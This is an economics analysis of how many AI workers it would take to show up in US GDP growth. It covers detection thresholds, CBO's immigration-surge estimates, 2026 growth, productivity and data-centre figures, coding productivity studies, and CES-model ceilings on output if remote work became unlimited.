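### How long a rise takes to stand out

A rise in growth caused by AI has to last for some time before anyone can tell it apart from chance variation. The quarterly standard deviation of 2.4 points given earlier implies 1.2 points for yearly growth if quarters are independent. Since they aren't, and the figures come from a fairly calm period, 1.5 to 2 points is a more realistic range.

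Averaging over n years divides this variation by √n. By a common convention, a rise of r points stands out once it is at least twice the remaining variation, so that r = 2 × SD / √n. Solving for n gives the number of years:

n = (2 × SD / r)²

| Extra growth a year | AI workers added in the first year (US) | Years to stand out | AI workers in place by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.4 million | 9 to 16 | 22 to 42 million |
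| 3 points | 7 million | 1 to 2 | 7 to 15 million |
| 10 points | 24 million | less than 1 | 24 million |

The last column doesn't rise steadily. Seven to fifteen million AI workers who arrive within two years are easier to detect than twice as many who arrive over a decade, because the number of years needed to detect a rise in growth falls with the square of the rise. The number of AI workers needed to move GDP noticeably therefore depends on how fast they arrive. The smallest workforce that could stand out is about 7 to 9 million, all added in one year. That would raise growth by three or four percentage points, but people could easily mistake a single good year for a recovery from a recession. A second such year would make the evidence much stronger and bring the total to 15 to 20 million.

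These waiting times are optimistic. After n years, a real rise of r points has only an even chance of passing the test, because random variation is as likely to put the measured average below the threshold as above it. A four-in-five chance of detecting a one-point rise would require waiting about twice as long, or 18 to 32 years.

The formula also treats normal growth as a known number. If an observer has to estimate it from the previous 20 years, one extra percentage point of growth takes between 16 and 80 years to stand out. The long US record of 2% growth helps only if growth would have stayed at 2% without AI, and it may not have. In *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026), the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that US growth will slow from 2.2% to 1.1% as a smaller share of people work. Offsetting that whole slowdown would eventually take about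 2.6 million AI workers a year. Growth would then stay at 2.2%, so comparing it with past growth would show no effect from AI.

These problems matter much less for larger rises. With a baseline estimated from 20 years of data, a rise of three percentage points still stands out within about two years.

### The immigration surge as a test

In the early 2020s the US unexpectedly gained several million workers. One category of immigrants consists mostly of people who entered illegally, received temporary permission to stay or overstayed a visa. Net immigration in this category had been about 200,000 a year, but CBO estimates that it reached 1.9 million in 2022 and 2.4 million in 2023.

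In February 2024, CBO raised its forecast of the 2033 labour force by 5.2 million people, mostly because of this surge. *Immigration Wave Delivers Economic Windfall. But There's a Catch* (2024), a news article reposted by AllSides, puts the increase at about 3%. With a labour share of 0.7, the first-order rule predicts a 2.1% rise in output. The advocacy group Immigration Impact reports that CBO expected immigration to add about 0.2 points a year to growth from 2024 to 2034. That comes to about 2% over the decade.

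The rule also predicts output per person fairly well. If the population grows by 3% and output by 2.1%, output per person falls by 0.9%. *The BASELINE and the BORDER CRISIS*, a House Budget Committee release, gives CBO's figure for 2034 as a 0.8% fall.

CBO's fuller study that July, *Effects of the Immigration Surge on the Federal Budget and the Economy*, compared its forecast with a scenario without the surge. In the forecast, the extra immigrants and their US-born children made up nearly 3% of the population in 2034, and real output was 2.9% higher. Output rose almost one for one with population, well above what the rule gives with a labour share of 0.7.

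CBO's breakdown explains most of the difference. Over 2024 to 2034, the larger population adds $7.8 trillion to output before adjusting for inflation. Output rises by another $1.5 trillion because the newcomers are more likely to work than the average resident, and by $0.6 trillion because of inventions by the 3% of adult newcomers who work in science and technology. Lower education and experience subtract $1.1 trillion, which implies that CBO counted each of these workers as about 0.88 of an average worker. Temporary effects add $0.1 trillion.

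All these amounts include the effect of extra capital. CBO expects firms to buy equipment for the larger workforce, and business investment accounts for 20% to 30% of the surge's contribution to growth up to 2029. When capital grows with labour, output rises nearly in proportion to the number of workers. The two CBO estimates are therefore close to the two cases above, in which one point of US growth takes 2.4 million workers if capital stays fixed and 1.65 million if it grows with the workforce.

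This test is weaker than it looks because both estimates are forecasts. CBO projects the economy's maximum sustainable output from the labour force, capital and productivity, using a model from the same family as Erdil and Besiroglu's equation (Betz, 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). The agreement shows that the simple rule reproduces a much more detailed calculation, but not that the economy responded this way. CBO also describes its own estimates as very uncertain.

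Immigrants also differ from AI workers in that they spend money. Consumer spending accounts for about half of the surge's contribution to growth up to 2029, and housing for another fifth. AI workers don't rent flats or buy groceries, so demand for what they produce has to come from their owners, customers who save money by using them, and firms that build more data centres. If those groups save most of their gains at first, output could rise more slowly than in CBO's immigration forecasts.

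The surge also shows how hard it can be to detect a large number of workers in GDP figures. By the detection formula, an effect of 0.2 points a year would take 225 to 400 years to detect. CBO could estimate the effect only because it counted the people and then modelled an economy without them. The surge has since reversed, and CBO now expects lower immigration to leave the US with 5.3 million fewer people in a decade, according to Fortune (2026). Adding five million AI workers over the same ten years would more than replace the lost labour, and US growth would hardly change.

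## Has AI labour begun to show in the statistics?

So far, AI labour has had no clear effect on US output. GDP is growing at close to its usual rate. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is growing faster than in the 2010s, but the timing doesn't match the progress of AI. Much of the talk about AI-driven growth concerns data centre construction, which adds to GDP whether or not AI systems do useful work.

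### Growth and productivity in late 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth in the first quarter was 2.1%, so the average for the year so far is about 2.9%. That is slightly below the 3.1% average since 1947 that James Hamilton gives in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Third-quarter growth was only about half a standard deviation above that average, if quarterly growth still varies as much as it did between 1983 and 2002.

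BEA may revise these figures substantially. Its first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Its second-quarter figure rose from 1.5% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 2.2% in the next estimate. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to third-quarter investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had revised its software prices. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on how statisticians measure software prices.

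Productivity is a better indicator of AI labour than GDP, because AI workers add output without adding to the hours people work. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports BLS's preliminary estimate that productivity in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and by 2.1% over the year. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. BLS published this estimate before BEA raised its GDP figure. These businesses produce about three quarters of GDP, so the revision could add about a percentage point to the quarterly rate and 0.3 points to the yearly one.

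AI may account for some of the improvement since 2019, but that period begins three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. BLS now estimates that productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) in the Polish financial daily Parkiet. Growth slowed while AI systems became much more capable. Two years of data can't show whether AI is raising productivity, since productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle.

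BLS also found that labour's share of output had fallen to 53%, the lowest since its records began in 1947. AI labour that replaced employees would lower the share, but the share was falling long before AI could replace anyone. At 53%, one percentage point of US growth would take 3.1 million AI workers instead of 2.4 million.

### Data centres add to GDP before AI does any work

GDP includes spending on new data centres and their chips as investment, even if the chips then sit idle. This spending adds to GDP growth only while it keeps rising, because a category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate.

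Early estimates of AI's contribution to growth were large. Rubinton and Patro (2026) measured it for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. An unsigned table in Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026) lists their 2025 results as 0.48 to 1.30 points of growth a quarter, and they estimated about one point for early in the year. ColoradoBiz reports that AI-related spending accounted for about 39% of growth over the first nine months. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* that the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1% without data centres and information processing technology.

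These estimates overstate what the boom added to American production, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP covers only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company installs $10 billion of imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by the same amount, and GDP doesn't change.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) made this correction for the Federal Reserve Board in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They added up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. The table takes their results from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

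| Quarter | Contribution before imports | Net imports | Contribution after imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | −0.61 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | −0.45 points | 0.73 points |

The 0.73 points were about a third of that quarter's growth. Both rows are approximate, because the national accounts have no category for AI. Computer investment includes ordinary office machines, and spending on power facilities includes work for customers unrelated to AI.

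The bank ING's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) reached a similar answer over a longer period. It found that investment in computers and software accounted for 44% of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, or 36% after subtracting imports. Knightley rounds this down to a third because some of the spending isn't for AI. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Chinn, 2026) found that AI-related investment and AI-related imports made contributions of about equal size. Because imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, the two would roughly cancel out, and the AI boom would account for little of that quarter's fast growth, at least in accounting terms.

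Even the corrected figures leave out what companies would otherwise have built. Knightley notes that other business investment fell year on year for six quarters in a row, up to early 2026. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes businesses that couldn't find construction workers because data centres had hired them. If the boom takes workers and money from other projects, it contributes less to growth than these figures indicate.

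Rising share prices have the opposite effect, because shareholders spend some of their gains. Knightley estimates that this extra spending equals about 0.44% of GDP. His estimate is generous because it attributes the whole $33 trillion rise in household financial wealth since ChatGPT's release to AI. The extra spending would also disappear if share prices fell.

### What customers pay for AI labour

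No statistical agency records the output of AI labour, but customers' payments give a rough idea of its size. The blog 01.me put the main AI providers' revenue at about $90 billion a year in early 2026. That is 0.3% of US GDP (about $31 trillion) and less than 0.1% of world output. Even if revenue has doubled since then, it is still well under 1% of US GDP.

Customers wouldn't keep paying for AI unless they expected it to be worth the price, so revenue gives a lower limit on the value of the work. The limit is rough, since some companies are still experimenting and may be paying for work that turns out to be useless. An average American worker costs about $130,000 a year if labour receives 70% of GDP, so $90 billion in revenue would pay for about 700,000 workers. The number working for the US economy would be smaller, because many customers are abroad.

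American households account for little of the spending on AI. Bank data cited by Knightley suggest that only 2–3% of them pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month, which comes to about $1 billion a year. Businesses buy most AI services, and they use them as an input, as a baker uses flour. These purchases raise GDP only if the business produces more as a result, or if it frees people and equipment to produce something elsewhere.

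Revenue could also be far below the value of the work. AI can do some programming for a small fraction of an engineer's pay, and competition among AI companies lets customers keep most of the saving. A company that uses its own models to write its own software earns no AI revenue from that work.

The productivity figures put a rough upper limit on the value of AI labour. If productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2022 than it did between 2007 and 2019, the extra growth adds up to about 2.6% of business output, or 2% of GDP, by late 2026. If AI caused all of it, AI labour would be worth about $600 billion a year to the US, which is nearly seven times the providers' revenue and equal to the output of 5 million average workers. The true figure could be higher only if some of AI's output is missing from the statistics, or if productivity growth without AI would have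 fallen below its 2007–2019 rate of 1.5%.

The five leading developers had enough computing power to run about 46 million AI workers at the end of 2025, so a shortage of it isn't what keeps these numbers low. Spread across that many workers, $90 billion is only about $2,000 a year each. Low prices explain part of that, and the rest is probably because much of the computing power goes to free users, short questions, or work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

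### From code to products that people use

AI labour should show up first in programming, because programmers adopted AI early and record nearly everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. A comparison with developers active at the time of adoption would have been less reliable, because many of them may have been using AI privately.

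The increases were smaller at each step from writing code to publishing it. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
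| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, since people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when to publish it. Their results imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, half the value economists often use for food and other goods.

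The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and changed little in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months, which Demirer and colleagues measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where a gain in output wouldn't depend on use by the public.

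*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they adopted AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company came close to its target after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

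Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that engineers later undid stayed flat. But each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests and increasingly approved them without comment. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound for the industry. They didn't measure whether the company sold more software.

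Averages across all programmers are much lower. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (small units of a program) in the US, but has raised the quarterly volume of code contributions by only 3.6%. The 3.6% average includes people who hardly use AI as well as heavy users.

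Even a large gain in programmers' productivity would be hard to see in GDP. Programmers' pay is roughly 1% of US GDP, so if they produced 30% more finished software, output would rise by about 0.3%. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, which is far too little to detect.

### How far AI has spread among companies

The evidence is thinner outside programming. The Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Soto and colleagues report that the share saying yes is rising and is generally higher among larger firms, but a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or the whole company depends on it. Other surveys they cite suggest that most use is still shallow.

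In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies that reported any effect from AI on their profits was flat compared with a year earlier. This doesn't prove that AI adds nothing, since competition can force a company to pass its savings on to customers. But if companies were replacing large numbers of employees with much cheaper AI workers, more of them would probably notice an effect on profits, at least at first.

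Soto and colleagues also found that productivity has grown faster in industries where AI can do more of the work, such as information, finance and professional services, than in those where it can do little, such as construction and hotels. But these trends have been fairly steady since before AI arrived, so AI can't explain the gap.

### How a real effect could stay hidden

Companies often have to reorganise before a new technology raises their output. Suppose ten people at a firm of 100 spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The firm sells about a tenth less while hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity falls. It has gained better procedures and trained staff, but GDP doesn't count most of that as investment. Once the new procedures raise output, measured productivity rises faster than true productivity, because statisticians don't count the procedures and training as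 capital either. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping before it climbs.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described this productivity J-curve in 2021. Soto and colleagues cite their work and note that measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies arrived years after the investment. The company that He and colleagues studied experienced a similar delay on a small scale, getting most of its gain after months of practice. But for reorganisation to hide a 1% gain in national output, companies would have to spend about 1% of all working hours on it, or the hours of 1.65 million full-time employees. That seems like a lot while most firms use AI only lightly.

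Falling prices can also hide output. Statisticians often estimate the output of a service by dividing what customers spend by a price index. If a law firm uses AI to cut its price for a contract from $1,000 to $500, the index should fall by half. If the index stays the same, the firm appears to produce half as much, even if it writes as many contracts as before. The output of AI labour could be especially easy to undercount, because AI labour is cheap and does much of its work in services. Soto and colleagues add that AI's output may be counted under the industries that use it, so a real gain could appear in the statistics without being traced to AI.

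Free services don't enter GDP, apart from any advertising that pays for them. If someone gets free legal advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer, GDP falls, even though she is better off. Rubinton and Patro report that 55% of Americans used generative AI in August 2025. If that is 150 million people, and each gets free help worth $100 a month, the total is $180 billion a year, or about 0.6% of GDP. That would be a large benefit to the public, but small compared with the thresholds for transforming an economy.

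### The effect may simply be small

If AI labour added very little, the statistics would look much as they do now. According to the Richmond Fed, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that large economy-wide gains are hard to derive from the tasks that AI models are meant to do. The coding studies support him in one respect, because most of the extra work never reached users, even in the occupation where AI has advanced furthest. The J-curve alone doesn't establish the optimistic view, since it allows for weak productivity today without showing that a rise will follow.

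Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, tells the Richmond Fed that AI is creating the potential for massive productivity gains. Current output is a poor guide to that potential because computing power and the range of tasks AI can do are both growing quickly. If AI labour were worth 0.3% of US GDP, a tenfold increase would bring it to 3%, enough to notice if it happened within a year or two. But the value of AI labour won't grow as fast as computing power if people still have to review everything AI produces.

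Soto and colleagues suggest a way to tell these possibilities apart before the difference is visible in GDP. If AI labour is starting to matter, productivity in information, finance and professional services should pull further ahead of productivity in construction and hotels.

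## How much could output grow if remote workers were unlimited?

If AI systems could do all remote work and companies could run as many as they liked, US output might rise by only a fifth or grow more than tenfold. In its study of remote work, Epoch AI considers a tenfold rise probable and a doubling pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate a gain of 18% under their preferred assumptions, even though they treat AI as infinitely productive. Yet both studies use the same kind of equation and put remote work at about a third of the economy.

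### The equation

Both studies use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, the equation that earlier gave the effect of small increases in remote work:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As before, Y is output, R is remote work, M is all other work, α is the remote share (34% in Epoch AI's study) and ρ is 1 − 1/σ. R and M both equal 1 today, so R = 10 means ten times as much remote work. A, the level of technology, cancels out when we compare output before and after a change in R. As σ approaches 1, the equation becomes Y = A · R^α · M^(1−α).

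With σ at 0.5, the equation reduces to Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/M). Ten times as much remote work shrinks the first fraction from 0.34 to 0.034, and output rises to 1 / 0.694, or 1.44 times its present level. A hundred times as much raises output to 1.51 times its present level. Adding still more remote work shrinks the first fraction toward zero, but the second stays at 0.66, so output can never exceed 1 / 0.66, or 1.52 times its present level.

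For any σ below 1, the ceiling on output relative to today is

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy that becomes unlimited. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The table gives output relative to today if the amount of other work doesn't change.

| Remote work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
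| 10 times | 1.19 | 1.44 | 1.83 | 2.19 | 3.85 |
| 100 times | 1.19 | 1.51 | 2.54 | 4.79 | 31 |
| 1,000 times | 1.19 | 1.51 | 2.99 | 10.5 | 302 |
| Unlimited | 1.19 | 1.52 | 3.48 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When σ is low, the first tenfold increase in remote work accounts for most of the gain in output from unlimited remote work, 86% of it at σ = 0.5 and 99% at σ = 0.3. If 34% of tasks means 34% of the labour force's time, Americans now do the remote work of about 56 million people, so a tenfold increase would take roughly 500 million AI workers. Going from there to 56 billion would raise output by only another 5% at σ = 0.5, but almost eightyfold at σ = 10.

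The number of AI workers that a country could usefully run therefore also depends on σ. Epoch AI calculated that running ten billion AI systems around the clock would take about 250 million H100s at maximum efficiency, and it thought the world might have that much computing power in the early 2030s. That is equivalent to 30 billion AI workers on eight-hour days, or 120 per chip. Epoch AI's later study of OpenAI implies a rate of only 15 per chip, at which the same workforce would need two billion chips. But if σ is 0.5 or less, the shortfall would hardly matter to the US, which would get nearly all the benefit from the first few per cent of those workers.

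### Why the two studies disagree

Workers receive about two thirds of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker with a computer could do, and that AI does all of it with infinite productivity. That makes s one third. With σ at 0.3, they find that output rises by 18% (their formula gives 19% when calculated exactly). With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output rises to 3.4 times its present level.

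Jones and Tonetti make the same calculation for software, which is about 2% of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, and by 6% if σ is 0.75. A superhuman programmer that could do nothing else would therefore have a small direct effect on the economy, however many copies a company ran. Their preferred figure for cognitive work is much larger, at 19%, and would be visible provided that the gain arrived within a decade or so. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.7 points a year to growth, enough to stand out in three to five years by the detection formula used earlier.

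With the same σ of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti get 1.5 times present output and Epoch AI gets about double, because Epoch AI assumes that half of the people whom AI displaces move into non-remote jobs. In an example with 100 workers, 34 do remote work and 66 do everything else. With unlimited AI, output depends only on the non-remote work. If the same 66 people keep doing it, output stops at 1.52 times its present level. If 17 of the 34 displaced people join them, the non-remote workforce grows by 26%, to 83, and the ceiling rises in the same proportion, to 1.91 times present output, which Epoch AI describes as a doubling.

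| Displaced remote workers who move to other jobs | Ceiling if σ = 0.3 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.52 | 3.48 |
| Half | 1.50 | 1.91 | 4.37 |
| All | 1.81 | 2.30 | 5.27 |

If σ is 0.3, moving half the displaced workers raises output by 26%, compared with 19% from the unlimited AI itself. Much of the benefit of automating office work would then come from having more people to build houses and look after patients.

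Epoch AI generously assumes that an accountant who becomes a roofer is as productive as an experienced roofer. If people who switched jobs were half as productive as those already doing the work, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 1.71 instead of 1.91. But Epoch AI also assumes that half of the displaced people produce nothing, which lowers the ceiling.

The two studies also treat capital differently, so one third and 34% are less alike than they look. Jones and Tonetti's third is a share of all income, including income from buildings and machines, so capital is part of what limits output. Epoch AI's equation includes only labour, which in effect assumes that firms add capital as fast as they need it. Under that assumption, cognitive work's share in Jones and Tonetti's figures rises from a third to half, and unlimited AI would raise output by 35% at σ = 0.3 and double it at σ = 0.5. Their 18%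 is best read as the gain before firms have time to add capital.

None of these adjustments comes close to explaining a tenfold rise, which depends almost entirely on σ. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, σ is 10. The table then gives 31 times present output for 100 times as much remote work, and 302 times for 1,000 times as much, so "more than ten" understates what the equation implies.

### How much work is remote?

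The ceiling also depends on the share of work that can be done remotely, which researchers have measured in different ways. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used surveys of workers in nearly 1,000 occupations. They ruled an occupation out if any of 15 conditions held, for example if most workers in it were outdoors every day, if the average worker used email less than once a month, or if handling objects was very important. They counted the remaining occupations as possible to do at home, which produced the 37% of jobs and 46% of wages given earlier.

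Dingel and Neiman call this an upper bound because their conditions exclude only jobs that people clearly can't do at home, not those that would merely be difficult to do there. Their method classes 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. Without teachers, the figure drops by about six percentage points. The method also produces some odd results, classing childcare workers and ushers as able to work from home but not travel agents or telephone operators. When Dingel and Neiman classified occupations by their own judgement instead, the results were similar overall but slightly lower.

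Epoch AI's count of remote tasks gives almost the same total as Dingel and Neiman's count of remote jobs, although Epoch AI found relatively few jobs that were entirely remote. Epoch AI suggests that Dingel and Neiman were asking what people could manage at home during a pandemic, which is a looser standard than doing the job properly through a computer. A primary school teacher can hold lessons by video for a few months, but few parents would want that permanently.

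At σ = 0.5, output could grow to at most 1.45 times its present level if the share is 31%, 1.59 times if it is 37%, and 1.85 times if it is 46%. Uncertainty about σ produces a much wider range.

Poorer countries have less remote work to automate. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that those with less than a third of US income per person may have only half the US share of jobs that people can do at home. At σ = 0.5, a share of 18% caps output at only 1.22 times its current level. World output would therefore probably rise by a smaller proportion than US output, unless poor countries also gained from cheaper imports or better technology.

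### Evidence from the pandemic

Nobody has observed an economy in which remote work became nearly free, so economists have to infer σ from other events. Epoch AI's main evidence for a high σ is the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, and GDP fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Many economists had expected a larger fall, and part of it came from the millions of people who stopped working altogether. Epoch AI argues that GDP would have fallen far more if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. It estimated a σ of 12.9 by fitting the CES equation to US data since 2008, though it warns against taking the exact number seriously.

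But someone who takes her laptop home is still doing the same tasks. If she could always have done them through a computer, they were already part of R, so neither R nor M changed when she left the office. Nurses, farm workers and lorry drivers kept doing the work that nobody could do remotely. The pandemic is good evidence that a lot of office work doesn't need an office, but it shows little about how output would change if there were a hundred times as much office work and the same number of nurses.

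Epoch AI acknowledges this alternative reading, in which the remote share is large and σ may be low, but argues that the choice between readings matters little because automating remote work would have a very large effect either way. By its own equation, the choice matters a great deal. If half of all work is remote, output can at most double when σ is 0.5, but can reach hundreds of times its present level when σ is 10. Dingel and Neiman warned against using their figures to estimate output under stay-at-home orders, because the jobs people can do at home probably depend heavily on the ones they can't.

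The GDP figures for 2020 may also miss losses of quality, such as any decline in care when doctors saw patients by video instead of in a clinic.

### Skilled and unskilled labour

Epoch AI uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers as a proxy for the elasticity between remote and non-remote workers, since remote jobs more often require a degree. It cites a review of 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most of the estimates lie between 1 and 3, but the review concludes that the true value is closer to 4. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), gives a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2, with smaller values in developing countries.

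Three years earlier, the same team had reached the opposite conclusion in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021). The 729 estimates of the elasticity of substitution they collected from 76 studies averaged 1.9, but the corrected value for the US was only 0.6 to 0.9. In the CES equation, output has a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1.

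The reversal probably has a lot to do with how economists estimate σ. They usually measure how much graduates' relative pay changes when the relative number of graduates rises. If the number rises by 10% and relative pay falls by 7%, σ is 10 divided by 7, or about 1.4. If pay falls by only 2.5%, σ is 4. Because σ is the inverse of the measured wage effect, it becomes enormous when that effect is close to zero and can even have the wrong sign, which is why the original studies implied values from −437 to 1,000.

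Researchers tend not to publish results that look weak or implausible. The 2021 version mainly corrected estimates of σ itself. Low and negative values were missing, which had pushed the average up, so the correction lowered it. The 2024 version corrected estimates of the wage effect. Small effects were missing, so the published ones were too large on average, and correcting for that shrinks the wage effect and raises σ. The 2024 version deserves more weight because it went through peer review and uses the quantity that most studies actually measure. But the estimate of σ moved from below 1 to 4 on largely the same evidence, so it is too unstable to base a forecast on.

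The proxy also has a deeper weakness. Havranek and colleagues point out that skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other partly because a skilled worker can take a menial job. An AI worker without a body can't stack shelves the way a lawyer could. Skilled jobs also can't always be done remotely. Surgeons and nurses are highly trained, but Dingel and Neiman classify only 5% of jobs in healthcare's professional and technical occupations as possible to do from home.

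### Food, cloth and computers

Epoch AI's pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from the studies of food and other goods mentioned earlier. It is a sensible low value, but the true value could be lower, even though Epoch AI calls 0.5 a lower bound. Households can at least choose a better restaurant when they become richer, but some production processes allow no substitution. For example, a builder with only one crew can't make up for the missing workers with more architectural drawings.

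Textiles, by contrast, became a larger part of the British economy when powered machines made spinning and weaving far cheaper during the industrial revolution. But Britain could sell its cloth abroad, so the industry could grow far beyond domestic demand. A country with a lead in AI might do the same with remote services for a while, but the world as a whole has nobody to export to.

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for σ on estimates of how easily firms replace workers with capital. When wages rise, firms use more of what their existing machines produce, and they also hand further tasks to machines. Measured elasticities between capital and labour include both responses, but σ in Jones and Tonetti's model covers only the first, so it should be lower than the measured figure. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates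 from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two problems of method. Other recent studies that Jones and Tonetti cite find values from 0.4 to 0.7. If those are right, σ could still be 0.3, but it could also be somewhat higher.

This evidence is broader than Epoch AI's, but it concerns how much machines and people depend on each other, not how much remote work and other work do. The two could differ. For example, an architect and a bricklayer may depend on each other more or less than a bricklayer and a cement mixer do.

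Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though the quantity of computing power grew enormously. As with farming, σ below 1 would explain the falling share.

Computers' share fell surprisingly little, though, from 4.3% to 3.0%. If the economy's computing power has grown a thousandfold since 2000, which is a cautious guess, and computers still did the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have cut their share to practically nothing. On the same assumptions, the actual drop would fit a σ of about 0.95. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share fell so little because firms kept giving computers new tasks, which raised it while cheaper computing lowered it. That is plausible, but it means we can't tell from the computer share alone how low σ is.

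The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from programming, where Demirer and colleagues' results implied an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. That human work, reviewing and releasing code, is also remote, so the estimate doesn't measure how remote work trades off against physical work. It also covers only a few years, and firms usually find more ways around a shortage given more time.

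### Which values make sense for very large increases?

If σ is 10 and remote work grows a hundredfold, the equation puts output at 31 times its present level. If every farmer, builder, nurse and driver then quit, output would fall only to 30 times its present level. With σ at 4, the economy would keep 92% of its output after they quit. In reality, people would starve without those workers, which counts against the high values of σ.

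The equation gives this result because it keeps σ constant however lopsided the economy becomes. An elasticity of 4 could be accurate for the changes labour economists study, in which one group grows by a few per cent a year, and still be wrong for a hundredfold increase. σ barely affects output when increases are small, as the rule for the first few million AI workers showed. It matters when increases are very large, and in that case the argument for a value below 1 is strong as long as AI can't do physical work. If σ is between 0.3 and 0.75 and half the displaced workers move, unlimited remote work would eventually raise US output to between 1.5 and 4.4 times its present level.

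Both ends of that range are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti try values of σ as low as 0.1 elsewhere in their paper, which would put the ceiling just 5% above present output if nobody moved. Values close to 1 raise the ceiling steeply, but an economy would need an enormous amount of remote work to approach it. At σ = 0.95, the ceiling is more than 2,000 times present output, while a thousandfold increase in remote work would raise output only eightfold.

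### Would new tasks lift the ceiling?

Automation has often created new kinds of work, but Jones and Tonetti argue that new remote tasks for an unlimited AI workforce wouldn't necessarily raise output. If every task is essential, each new one is another potential weak link, and adding it can lower output. They prefer to think in terms of new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they went from hand tools to an ox and plough, and then to a satellite-guided tractor.

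That seems right for production but less convincing for what people buy. If AI workers invented entertainment or services that people valued more than physical goods, they would shift their spending towards these, and remote work would become a better substitute. Jones and Tonetti tried a version of their model in which new products add value, and report that many of its predictions were the same.

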